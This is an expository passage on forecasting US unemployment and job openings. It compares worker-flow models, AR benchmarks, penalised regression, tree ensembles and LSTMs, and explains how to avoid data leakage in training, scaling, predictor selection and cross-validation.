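If unemployment is 5.0%, $s$ is 0.03 and $f$ is 0.45, then $u^*$ is 0.03/0.48, or 6.25%, and $\beta$ is 0.38. The forecast is 5.5% after one month, 5.95% after three and 6.2% after twelve, while the no-change forecast stays at 5.0%. The flows contain information about the direction of unemployment that its current level does not.

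In *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, Barnichon and Nekarda (2012) turned this into a forecasting model. They estimated $f$ from the number of unemployed people and the number unemployed for less than five weeks. Anyone unemployed for longer was already in the previous month's count, so the rest of that count must have left unemployment. They then solved for the $s$ that reproduced the observed change in unemployment. They forecast both rates with a VAR that also included new claims for unemployment insurance and a help-wanted index, and fed the results into the equation above.

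The paper compares its forecasts with those in the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings, and with the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points.

| Period | Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–2006 | Worker flows | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 1976–2006 | Greenbook | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
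| 1976–2006 | Survey median | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 2007–2012 | Worker flows | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| 2007–2012 | Survey median | 0.17 | 0.46 | 1.58 |

Up to 2006, the flow model was clearly more accurate than the survey for the current quarter, and its small lead for the next quarter could have been due to chance. In the Great Recession and its aftermath, the model lost most of its short-run advantage, and the survey was much more accurate at longer horizons. Barnichon and Nekarda trace part of the model's decline to people leaving the labour force, which the two-rate model ignores. A version with separate flows into and out of the labour force had an error of 0.13 for the current quarter, but it was even less accurate than the two-rate model four quarters ahead.

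The method works best at short horizons because the US labour market adjusts quickly. On average, US unemployment closes 90% of the gap to $u^*$ in about four months, so today's flows help little in forecasting next year's rate. The same adjustment takes almost three years in Germany, according to *Forecasting unemployment across countries* (Barnichon and Garda, 2016), which applied the method to six countries. In the US, the method beat professional forecasters only at one quarter ahead. At one year ahead, the professionals' RMSE was 1.49 times the flow model's in Germany and 1.79 times in Spain, so the flow model's errors were 33% and 44% smaller, not 50% and 80% as the paper states. Barnichon and Garda also chose each country's VAR by its average forecast error, an advantage the professionals did not have, but report that other specifications changed the results little.

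In *Lessons for Forecasting Unemployment in the United States*, Meyer and Tasci (2015) compared the flow model with a monthly AR model with six lags, using 420 monthly forecast origins from 1976 to 2010. The flow model's RMSE was 19% lower for the current quarter and 8% lower at four quarters. Much of this improvement came from two timely indicators, insurance claims and the help-wanted index. When they were removed, the flow model's current-quarter RMSE rose from 0.157 to 0.201, slightly worse than the AR model's 0.194.

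The two papers report different results on this. Barnichon and Nekarda had tried the same removal on a smaller set of dates and still found an error almost 20% below the Greenbook's for the current quarter. Their flow equation also beat an ordinary VAR with the same data, but the ordinary VAR was slightly better in Meyer and Tasci's test. None of the models in that later test had a statistically significant advantage over the AR benchmark beyond four quarters over the full period.

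Flow-based forecasts did well again in the pandemic. Şahin, Tasci and Yan, in *Unemployment in the Time of COVID-19*, report that theirs was considerably better at predicting both the 2020 unemployment peak and the rapid fall that followed. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, find that a flow-based forecast beat both a no-change forecast and the economists' consensus over 2018–2026, but significantly so only during the pandemic. The method is a strong benchmark for the next unemployment figure, especially when the rate is moving fast. It cannot be applied directly to job openings, because JOLTS counts hires and separations but not how many openings employers create or withdraw each month.

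### Conditions for a fair comparison

A benchmark is fair only if it forecasts from the same dates as the model it is compared with. Meyer and Tasci found 13 Greenbook forecasts that predated an employment report their own models had used, so they dropped those dates, leaving 114 of 127.

The benchmark and the neural network must also forecast over the same horizon. A common mistake is to have an ARIMA model forecast the whole test period from a single origin while the network receives the latest actual value every month. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.98, forecasting 93 test months from one origin gives an expected RMSE more than four times that of forecasting each month from the previous month's actual value. A network could therefore beat the single-origin forecasts by a wide margin and still be less accurate than the same AR(1) forecasting one month ahead.

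A model and its benchmark also need the same information, including the same vintage and the same months of each series. Barnichon and Nekarda gave their model data for the first month of the quarter because the surveyed professionals had it. But they used the latest vintage of the unemployment-insurance claims and help-wanted figures, judging the revisions to be small. Meyer and Tasci warn that such data may give a model some advantage from hindsight.

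All the models in a comparison should be refitted on the same schedule. Consolo and colleagues re-estimate every model each time they add a month of data. If one model is refitted on pandemic data and its rival keeps coefficients from 2019, the comparison partly measures the value of recent data. Barnichon and Nekarda got more accurate forecasts by fitting to the latest 15 years than to the full history, so a benchmark should be allowed the same choice of fitting window as its rival.

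Equal information has a further consequence for models with many inputs. Suppose that a random forest, an average of many decision trees, uses twenty predictors and beats an AR model. The gain may come from the trees or from the predictors, and this comparison cannot separate them. Four models can:

| | Own past values only | Own past values and twenty predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | AR | Factor regression or Bayesian VAR |
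| Machine learning | Random forest | Random forest |

Differences in accuracy within a column come from the algorithm, and those within a row from the data. If the AR model has an RMSE of 0.20 and both models in the right-hand column have 0.17, the forest's RMSE is 15% lower than the AR model's, but so is that of a linear model with the same predictors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues structure their tests this way, using the AR model as the starting point when only past values are available and the factor regression when there are many predictors.

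## Fitting machine-learning models to a few hundred months

Machine-learning models can represent patterns that a linear equation cannot, such as a drop in sales that reduces hiring only when credit is already tight. Estimating such flexible models well takes more data, and the job openings series has only 311 monthly values.

### Three parts of a forecast error

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues split the error of a forecast into three parts. Let $Z_t$ be the predictors known in month $t$, $g^*$ the true relationship between them and the target, $g$ the best model of the type the researcher has chosen, and $\hat{g}$ the version fitted to the data, which produces the forecast. The forecast error, $y_{t+h} - \hat{g}(Z_t)$, is then the sum of

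$$\begin{aligned}
\text{approximation error} &= g^*(Z_t) - g(Z_t) \\
\text{estimation error} &= g(Z_t) - \hat{g}(Z_t) \\
\text{noise} &= y_{t+h} - g^*(Z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Approximation error comes from a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the best version of the model. Noise is whatever the predictors cannot explain. For job openings, noise includes the survey's sampling error, which has a standard error of about 214,000. If a model's one-month RMSE is 300,000, sampling error accounts for about half of its mean squared error.

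A more flexible model usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. In an ordinary linear regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ months, estimation error raises the mean squared error by roughly $k/n$ of the noise variance. With 218 training months, a regression on twelve lags (13 coefficients) has an RMSE about 3% higher than it would with unlimited data. For a regression on two lags of each of twenty predictors (41 coefficients), the increase is about 10%. For a persistent series like the AR(1) in the previous section, a forecast from past values could beat the no-change forecast by at most 0.5% at one month, so even the smaller regression could easily do worse than no-change.

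Flexible models should help when the true relationship is far from linear, the predictors are informative about the target, and there are enough data to find the pattern. The tests by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, which began in 1980 with 20 years of training data, fit this description. Nonlinear models helped most at long horizons and when they had many predictors. Random forests made forecasts of unemployment, housing starts and an interest-rate spread less accurate when the only predictors were the series' own past values.

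### Penalised regression

Regularisation is any restriction that limits a model's flexibility in order to reduce estimation error. Penalised regression does this by charging for large coefficients. The elastic net chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t}(y_{t+h} - Z_t\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k}\left(\alpha|\beta_k| + (1-\alpha)\beta_k^2\right)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the coefficients shrink, and $\alpha$ sets the form of the penalty, with $\alpha = 0$ for ridge regression and $\alpha = 1$ for the lasso. Suppose there are 200 months of data, $\lambda$ is 50, and the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of one. Ridge regression then multiplies every coefficient by 0.8, so 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.1 becomes 0.08. The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by 0.125, stopping at zero, so 0.5 becomes 0.375 and 0.1 becomes zero. The lasso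 therefore drops weak predictors that ridge regression would keep.

The effect of the penalty depends on whether the model predicts the level of openings or the change. If it predicts the level, a strong penalty also shrinks the coefficient on last month's level, which moves the forecast towards the average of the training period. If it predicts the change, the same penalty moves the forecast towards last month's level plus the average monthly change in that period, which is a much better starting point for a persistent series.

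### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression makes the ridge forecast nonlinear by comparing the current month with every month in the training data:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \sum_{i}\hat{\alpha}_i\,K(Z_i, Z_t), \qquad K(Z_i, Z_t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Z_i - Z_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function $K$ measures how similar two months are. It is 1 when their predictors are identical, 0.61 when the predictors are a distance $\sigma$ apart, and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. A single formula, $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, gives the weights $\hat{\alpha}$, where $K$ is now the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training months. Fitting is fast on a few hundred months, and two researchers with the same data and settings get the same result.

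A larger $\sigma$ makes the forecast smoother, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it depend less on any one month. If the current month is unlike all earlier ones, every similarity is close to zero, and so is the forecast. Researchers normally subtract the mean from the target first, so a forecast of zero corresponds to the training average.

### Trees, random forests and boosting

A regression tree divides the training months into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether openings are above 7.0 million. At each step, the algorithm tries every predictor and every cut-off and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error. It stops when the groups are small enough or further splits gain too little. The tree's forecast for a new month is the average outcome of the training months in the same group:

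$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m\,\mathbb{1}(Z_t \in R_m)$$

where $R_m$ is one of the $M$ groups and $c_m$ is its average outcome.

Single trees are unstable because a few changed values can alter an early split and everything below it. A random forest averages many trees, often 500. It fits each tree to a random resample of the training months and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split. The trees then make different errors, which partly cancel in the average.

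*A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) points out that the standard resampling breaks up the order of the months by drawing them one at a time. One remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive months. Including lagged values among the predictors also preserves some information about order, since each row then includes values from recent months.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. Each new tree $f_m$ predicts the errors that remain after the earlier trees, and the model adds only a fraction $\eta$ of its output:

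$$F_m(Z) = F_{m-1}(Z) + \eta f_m(Z)$$

The fraction $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is 0.1 and each tree fits the remaining errors perfectly, 22 trees remove about 90% of the original error. With noisy data, much of what the later trees fit is noise, so the number of trees matters far more than in a random forest. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes boosting as usually more accurate than random forests but with more settings to calibrate. These are hard to calibrate on short series because there is little data for choosing them.

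### Why trees missed the surge of 2021–22

A tree's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it cannot be higher than the highest outcome in the training data. The same is true of a random forest, which averages trees. Boosted trees add up corrections, so their forecasts can go somewhat beyond the training range, but they also stop responding to a predictor once it passes its outermost cut-off.

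In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, job openings were above their pre-2021 high of 7.594 million in every month from February 2021 to March 2024. A random forest trained on levels up to the end of 2020 cannot predict above that high, so its forecasts would have been too low in all 38 months, and by at least 4.7 million at the March 2022 peak.

A tree with a single cut-off at 7.0 million openings makes the same forecast whenever openings are above that level. Openings were above it in 19 months before December 2020, and averaged 7.24 million in the months that immediately followed each of them. The tree therefore forecasts 7.24 million whether openings are now 7.1 million or 12.3 million. At the March 2022 peak, its forecast for April would have been 4.6 million too low, while a no-change forecast would have been 0.4 million too high.

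Refitting the forest every month raises the highest value it can predict whenever openings reach a new record high, but only to that record. When openings rise from one record high to the next, a refitted forest can therefore at best match the no-change forecast.

The usual remedy is to forecast the change in openings and add it to the last known level. The largest monthly rise during the surge was 847,000, in April 2021. The training data up to 2020 included a larger rebound of 1,006,000 in May 2020, so every monthly rise in the surge was within the range of a forest trained on changes.

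Changes over a longer period do not have this advantage. Up to the end of 2020, the largest twelve-month rise in openings was 1.3 million. Over the next twelve months, they rose by 4.7 million. A forest trained on twelve-month changes could have forecast at most 8.1 million for December 2021, when openings reached 11.5 million.

### Levels and changes on 59 monthly series

Gogas measured the effect of this choice on 59 monthly series drawn at random from the M4 forecasting competition, a standard collection of business, finance, economic and demographic series. The models forecast each series from only its previous twelve months, as levels or as changes. The software trained them on the first 80% of each series and scored them on the rest. The comparison included AutoARIMA, which chooses the terms of an ARIMA model automatically.

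The accuracy measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which makes errors comparable across series. For monthly data, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|}{\frac{1}{T-12}\sum_{t=13}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-12}|}$$

where $T$ is the number of training months. The denominator is the average error, within the training period, of a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. The table gives the average MASE over the 59 series.

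| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Linear regression, levels | 0.59 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| Linear regression, changes | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Random forest, levels | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
| Random forest, changes | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Gradient boosting, levels | 1.55 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 2.73 |
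| Gradient boosting, changes | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.39 |

When the random forest predicted levels, its error was almost three times AutoARIMA's at one month and more than twice AutoARIMA's at twelve. Its error was also far larger than that of a no-change forecast. Predicting changes instead closed 94% of the forest's gap to AutoARIMA at one month and 98% at twelve. For gradient boosting, the same switch closed 91% and 92% of the gap.

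Once the target was a change, linear regression was more accurate than both tree methods at every horizon. The trees' flexibility therefore did not improve accuracy on these inputs, which agrees with what Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found for forests that had only a series' own past. The no-change forecast is a weaker benchmark here than for headline job openings, because the M4 collection includes many seasonal series.

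Subtracting a recent average is an alternative to differencing for removing the trend. In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, Martínez and Frías (2026) compared several methods on 23,000 yearly M4 series. In about 76% of the series, test values fell outside the training range. A single tree had a mean MASE of 7.90 on the raw levels and 4.02 with differencing, which the software applied only where a statistical test indicated a need for it. Subtracting the average of the last five values from both the target and the predictors reduced the error to 3.39. A random forest with the same adjustment reached 3.17, compared with 3.40 for ARIMA and 3.44 for exponential smoothing. Trees can therefore compete with classical models on short series when the trend is handled well, although these were yearly data with strong trends.

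Predicting levels can still work better than predicting changes when a series keeps returning to a familiar range. In Gogas's test on US unemployment, a random forest from the library MLForecast had a twelve-month RMSE of 1.80 percentage points when it predicted levels and 1.92 when it predicted changes. The jump in unemployment in April 2020 dominates those errors, so the difference is weak evidence in favour of levels.

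A model that predicts changes can also use levels as predictors. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, using ten US monthly series over 38 years. They gave the models levels and moving averages of past values alongside the usual differenced data. Models with such additions had the lowest RMSE for eight of the ten series at one month ahead and for nine at three months. For job openings, a model that includes the level could learn that a large fall is more likely from 12 million than from 6 million, which it could not learn from the latest changes alone.

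### How an LSTM makes a forecast

An LSTM reads the predictors one month at a time and carries two sets of numbers forward. The cell state $c_t$ is its long-term memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is its output for the month. Three gates, with values between 0 and 1, control how the memory changes. *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard equations:

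$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ holds the month's predictors, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each month, the network does the following:

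1. It computes the forget gate $f_t$, which sets how much of the old memory to keep.
2. It computes a candidate memory $\tilde{c}_t$ from the new data, and the input gate $i_t$, which sets how much of the candidate to add.
3. It updates the memory to $c_t$.
4. It computes the output gate $o_t$, which sets how much of the memory appears in $h_t$.

After the network processes the last month, a linear equation turns the hidden state into a forecast. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the squared error on the training months.

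If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 28% of a piece of memory is left after a year, compared with 89% if it stays at 0.99. Because the gates depend on the data, the network can keep old information in calm periods and discard it after a shock, whereas an AR model uses the same coefficients every month.

In practice, an LSTM's memory reaches back only as far as the window of months it is given. *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems* (Chan-Lau and Quach, 2025) used 14-month windows for monthly data and reset the memory to zero at the start of each window. Anything that happened more than 14 months earlier could affect a forecast only through the trained weights.

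An LSTM's forecasts also have an upper limit. Every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the weights in the final linear equation determine the largest value it can produce. Unlike a random forest's limit, this one can be above the highest training value. But the training data contain no examples above that value, so they provide little information about how forecasts should behave in that range.

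### Counting the parameters

Each gate and the candidate memory has its own weights for the inputs, weights for the previous hidden state, and constants. A layer with $d$ inputs and $u$ units (entries in its hidden state) therefore has

$$4\left[(d+u)u + u\right]$$

parameters, which is the count that *SLIM LSTMs* (2018) gives in slightly different notation. Layers can be stacked so that the units of one become the inputs of the next. The network that Kim used for US job openings had 20 inputs and six layers:

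| Layer | Inputs | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 256 | 283,648 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 82,176 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 12,416 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 8,320 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 3,136 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 72 |
| Total | | | 389,768 |

The model has about 2,300 parameters for each of its 168 training months, whereas an AR model with three lags has four in total.

A network with many parameters can still be accurate. Training starts from small random weights, and stopping it early keeps the fitted function fairly smooth. Researchers can also apply dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network's output does not depend too heavily on any one of them. But the network can still fit the training months almost perfectly, including their noise, so its training error is almost useless for judging its forecasts. In their paper on data transformations, Goulet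 Coulombe and colleagues note that a deep network could in principle learn useful transformations on its own. They think this will not work when there are few data points, many predictors and a noisy target, as in macroeconomic forecasting.

Chan-Lau and Quach used an automatic search to set the size of their network, allowing up to seven layers and 600 units. For six monthly US series, including industrial production and the federal funds rate, the search selected one layer of 57 units. This network has about 15,000 parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as the six-layer network, and was trained on about 30 years of data. On test data from 2015 to 2025, a standard VAR still had a lower one-month RMSE for four of the six series.

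On quarterly data, the LSTM was more accurate than the VAR for all six series. For unemployment, its RMSE was 1.59 standard deviations, against 4.01 for the VAR. This network had twice as many parameters as the monthly one and about a third as many training dates, so size alone does not explain its success. The VAR was a weak benchmark because, with eight lags of six series, each equation had 49 coefficients to estimate from about 120 quarters. Its errors were also largest from 2020, when extreme inputs could push its linear forecasts to extreme values. The LSTM's bounded hidden state limits that effect.

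### Forecasting several months ahead

For longer horizons, machine-learning models use the same direct and iterated methods as AR models do. Machine-learning researchers usually call the iterated method recursive.

Recursion has two extra problems with machine-learning models. The first is that if a model uses twenty other predictors, recursion requires forecasts of those too. Chan-Lau and Quach deal with this by having the network forecast all of its own inputs. The second is that a nonlinear model can give very different forecasts for two nearby inputs. Suppose a tree has a cut-off at 7.5 million and the one-month forecast is 7.4 million, give or take 0.3 million. The next step is calculated as if openings were certain to be below the cut-off, even though there is a real chance that they will be above it.

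Direct forecasts avoid both problems but leave fewer training examples. With 218 training months and twelve lags, a model forecasting one month ahead has 206 examples, and one forecasting twelve months ahead has 195. The twelve-month examples also overlap, since neighbouring twelve-month changes share eleven months.

In Gogas, neither direct nor recursive forecasting was better overall. With changes as the target, direct random forests had a twelve-month MASE of 1.30, compared with 1.49 for recursive ones, but recursive linear regression was slightly better than direct, at 1.22 compared with 1.28. The direct and recursive versions used different software and tuning, so the multi-step method may not explain the whole difference.

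A third option is to fit a separate direct model to each future month's change and add up the forecasts. This gives the same answer as forecasting the total change directly if the models are plain linear regressions, but not if they are penalised regressions or trees, because each model can then choose different predictors and a different amount of regularisation. In their paper on data transformations, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found this method more accurate for almost all measures of real economic activity at most horizons, with gains of up to 30%. It would also loosen the limit on twelve-month forecasts of openings, because twelve monthly rises can add up to more than any twelve-month rise in the training data.

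### Averaging over random seeds

Two training runs of the same network on the same data give different forecasts, because each starts from different random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights. Gogas fitted a small neural network 20 times to a standard medical dataset. The standard deviation of the network's RMSE across seeds was 2% to 3% of the mean, depending on the software, compared with about 1% for a random forest. If the spread is similar for labour-market series, the choice of seed can affect accuracy more than the use of past values does in the AR(1) example, where the gain over a no-change forecast is at most 0.5%.

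Averaging the forecasts from 50 independent runs reduces the standard deviation due to the seed to about a seventh of its value for a single run. It does not remove the error that all the runs share from being trained on the same few hundred months.

Averaging the forecasts is different from averaging the errors. If one run's forecast is 200,000 too high and another's is 200,000 too low, the average of their RMSEs is 200,000, but their average forecast is exactly right. Researchers should state which average they report and use it for every model that depends on a seed.

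### Pooling related series

More data also reduce estimation error. A researcher cannot lengthen the JOLTS series but can fit one model to many related series at once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates job openings by industry, region and state. Using 311 months for the 50 states and the District of Columbia would give almost 16,000 monthly values instead of 311. Openings rates or percentage changes would put large and small states on the same scale.

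The gain is much smaller than these numbers suggest, because state labour markets move together. If $m$ series have an average correlation of $\rho$, they estimate a common average only as precisely as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent series. For 51 series and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Pooling also adds no new recessions or pandemics, since every state went through the same ones.

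Pooling helps more with patterns that differ between series. An industry whose openings rate was already very high before 2021 would give a tree examples in a range that the national rate had never reached. But pooling adds approximation error if the industries behave differently, because a single model has to fit them all. Pretrained forecasting models extend pooling to very large collections of series, most of them unrelated to labour markets.

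## Keeping future information out of training and tuning

Leakage means training a model on information that was not available on the forecast date. It makes the model look more accurate in a test than it would be in practice. It can also change the ranking of models, because a flexible model can use leaked information that a simple benchmark cannot.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 political science papers on predicting civil war that shared their code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced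 it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 means chance).

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews of such errors from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are counts of known cases, not error rates, and most of the reviewers in the 2023 survey read the papers but not the code. The list has no entry for economics, so it does not show how common leakage is in labour-market forecasting.

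### Predictors from the same month

Joining several monthly series by date can cause leakage, because each row then combines figures for the same month regardless of when they were released. The JOLTS figures for hires and quits in October 2026 came out in the same release as October's job openings, so nobody could have used them to forecast those openings. Including the openings rate as a predictor would cause even more leakage, because the number of openings can be calculated almost exactly from that rate and employment.

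One symptom of leaked future information is a forecast error well below the survey's own sampling error. Another is a sharp loss of accuracy when the researcher delays every predictor by a month. The remedy is to record each value's release date and drop any value released after the forecast date. Using revised figures is a subtler form of the same leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes these leaks from a pretrained model's memorisation of the test data, a problem that cleaning the dataset cannot fix.

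### Filling gaps backwards

A common shortcut with missing data is to fill each gap with the next available value. Suppose that an index of online postings starts in January 2016 and the openings data start in 2001:

| Month | Published index | Index after backward filling |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | – | 100 |
| December 2015 | – | 100 |
| January 2016 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2016 | 101 | 101 |

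A training period from January 2001 to December 2018 has 216 months. In 180 of them, the index repeats a single value from 2016, so a forecast dated 2005 uses a figure from eleven years later.

The copies can also create a false relationship. Suppose that the index averages 110 over 2016–18, with a standard deviation of 6, and has no relation to openings within those three years. Suppose also that openings average 4.0 million before 2016 and 6.5 million afterwards. A regression on the 36 real months gives a slope of zero. On all 216 months, the slope in millions of openings per index point is

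$$\frac{\frac{180 \times 36}{216} \times 10 \times 2.5}{\frac{180 \times 36}{216} \times 10^2 + 36 \times 6^2} = \frac{750}{4{,}296} \approx 0.175$$

The copied values have turned the index into a marker for the years before 2016, when openings were lower. If the index later rises from 110 to 130, the forecast rises by 3.5 million for no good reason.

In this example, backward filling would probably make the test results worse. It inflates a model's apparent accuracy more directly when the gaps are short. If a program copies a quarterly figure for March back into January and February, a forecast made in January uses data from March.

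A long run of identical values at the start of a column suggests that later values were used to fill earlier gaps, as does a quarterly figure that changes at the start of the quarter instead of the end. A researcher can leave the index out until it has enough history, or start the whole sample in 2016, which leaves 130 months up to October 2026. For short gaps, the researcher can use the last published value.

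Forecasters can also fill gaps with an average if they calculate it only from the training rows. In a test on artificial data, Gogas found that computing fill values and outlier limits once for the whole training period, instead of separately for each validation round, changed accuracy scores by 0.03 or less. The civil-war case shows that the effect can be much larger, especially if the filling method estimates missing values from the other columns, including the target.

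### Scaling on the whole sample

Neural networks and penalised regressions usually need inputs on a common scale. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the data run from 0 to 1. Job openings ranged from 2.2 million to 7.6 million up to the end of 2020, so scaling with only those data turns the 2018 high of 7.6 million into 1.0. Scaling with the whole sample, which peaks at 12.3 million in March 2022, turns the same 2018 value into 0.53.

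The choice of scaling period matters most if the network's output always lies between 0 and 1. With scaling based on the training period, the network then cannot forecast above 7.6 million. Scaling on the whole sample raises that limit to the later peak, which nobody could have known in 2020. Ordinary regression and trees give the same forecasts however the predictors are scaled.

A scaled training series that never reaches 1, or a standardised one whose training average is not zero, is a sign that test data leaked into the scaling. Computing the scaling figures on the training rows alone and applying them unchanged to the test rows prevents this, though some test values may then exceed 1. *Beyond Greenwashing* (2026), a study of international capital flows, recomputes the figures for every historical training window. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that splitting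 the data after a transformation cannot remove information that the transformation has already used.

### Choosing predictors on the whole sample

Researchers often start with more than a hundred candidate predictors and keep the most promising. They then estimate the model's accuracy by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts called folds and repeatedly fits the model on some folds and scores it on another. If they chose the predictors using all the rows, the scored fold has already influenced the choice.

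Gogas used 80 rows of data with 120 predictors of pure noise to measure how much selecting predictors before cross-validation inflates a model's score. Selecting them once, on all the training rows, gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77 for a model with no predictive ability. Repeating the selection inside each fold gave 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In its manual mode, an earlier version of Gogas's software also selected predictors before cross-validation, until a reviewer pointed out the mistake.

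The reason is the number of candidate predictors. With 80 independent rows, the correlation between a noise predictor and the target has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the strongest of 120 such correlations is typically about 0.3. For job openings, with 218 training months and the 134 series in the database that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used, the strongest chance correlation would be almost 0.2. It would be higher if both the predictors and the target were persistent, because neighbouring months would then add little independent information.

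When future information leaks into the selection of predictors, the cross-validation score is usually far better than the score on later months. A list of chosen predictors that changes greatly from fold to fold is another warning sign. Researchers should repeat the whole selection inside every fold, using only that fold's training rows.

### Expanding and rolling windows

A time-ordered test moves the forecast origin forward step by step. With an expanding window, the model trains on everything up to the origin, so the training period grows at each step. With a rolling window, the training period has a fixed length and drops its oldest month when it adds a new one. The table shows three steps of a test with a three-month horizon, using the last published month as the origin. Each training row is dated by its predictors.

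| Origin | Expanding window | Rolling window of 120 rows | Month to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | December 2000 to October 2019 | November 2009 to October 2019 | April 2020 |
| February 2020 | December 2000 to November 2019 | December 2009 to November 2019 | May 2020 |
| March 2020 | December 2000 to December 2019 | January 2010 to December 2019 | June 2020 |

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use an expanding window because more data may reduce the estimation error of flexible models. A model trained on a rolling window adapts faster after a lasting change, but rare events drop out of its training data as the window moves forward. A recession was about to start, but the rolling windows in the table contain no earlier one.

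In both designs, there is a gap of two rows between the last training row and the origin. A row dated $t$ has the target $y_{t+h}$, so at an origin $T$ it is usable only if

$$t + h \le T$$

This rule removes the $h-1$ rows just before the origin. For a twelve-month forecast from January 2020, it removes the eleven rows from February to December 2019. The row for April 2019, for example, has April 2020 as its target, so keeping it would train the model on the pandemic collapse it is meant to forecast.

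This leak is easy to miss because the targets that the gap removes may all fall outside the test period. Gogas's software leaves the gap only if the user requests it. One sign of the leak is an advantage at long horizons that shrinks when the researcher adds the gap. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) defines its validation and test periods by the month being forecast, so the training sample ends earlier as the horizon lengthens.

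Model settings, such as penalty strength or tree depth, also need to be chosen without future information. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a nested design in which an outer loop splits the data by date to measure accuracy, and an inner loop splits each outer training period again to choose the settings. The same gap is needed before every validation period. Tuning should also be fair. *Beyond Greenwashing* runs a separate search for each family of models so that the linear benchmarks get their full share of attempts.

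### The dispute over shuffled cross-validation

Standard K-fold cross-validation assigns rows to $K$ folds at random. With monthly data, the model is then trained on months both before and after most of the months it is scored on. If each row is a 14-month window, neighbouring rows share 13 months, so the training data contain near copies of the scored rows.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperature records. Its RMSE was 1.63 degrees with a random 80/20 split and 1.78 with a split by date. Part of this 8% difference may come from the different test days. They also compared building the input windows before and after the split. In ten-fold cross-validation, building them before the split made the error look up to 20.5% lower. For single splits by date, the effect was usually below 5%, plausibly because a test window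 that reaches back into the training period contains only data that a forecaster would have had.

Some papers, such as *Beyond Greenwashing*, reject K-fold outright for such data. But Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. If the lags in a row contain everything useful about the past, the remaining errors are unpredictable noise, and the order of the rows matters much less. In their experiments, K-fold also compared well with time-ordered evaluation, partly because it uses all the data for scoring.

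A forecaster can check the condition that the model's errors are uncorrelated. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, document software that tests for correlation over 24 lags by default. If the test finds significant correlation, they advise against using the cross-validated errors, which may be too low. Direct forecasts several months ahead normally have correlated errors because the errors cover overlapping periods.

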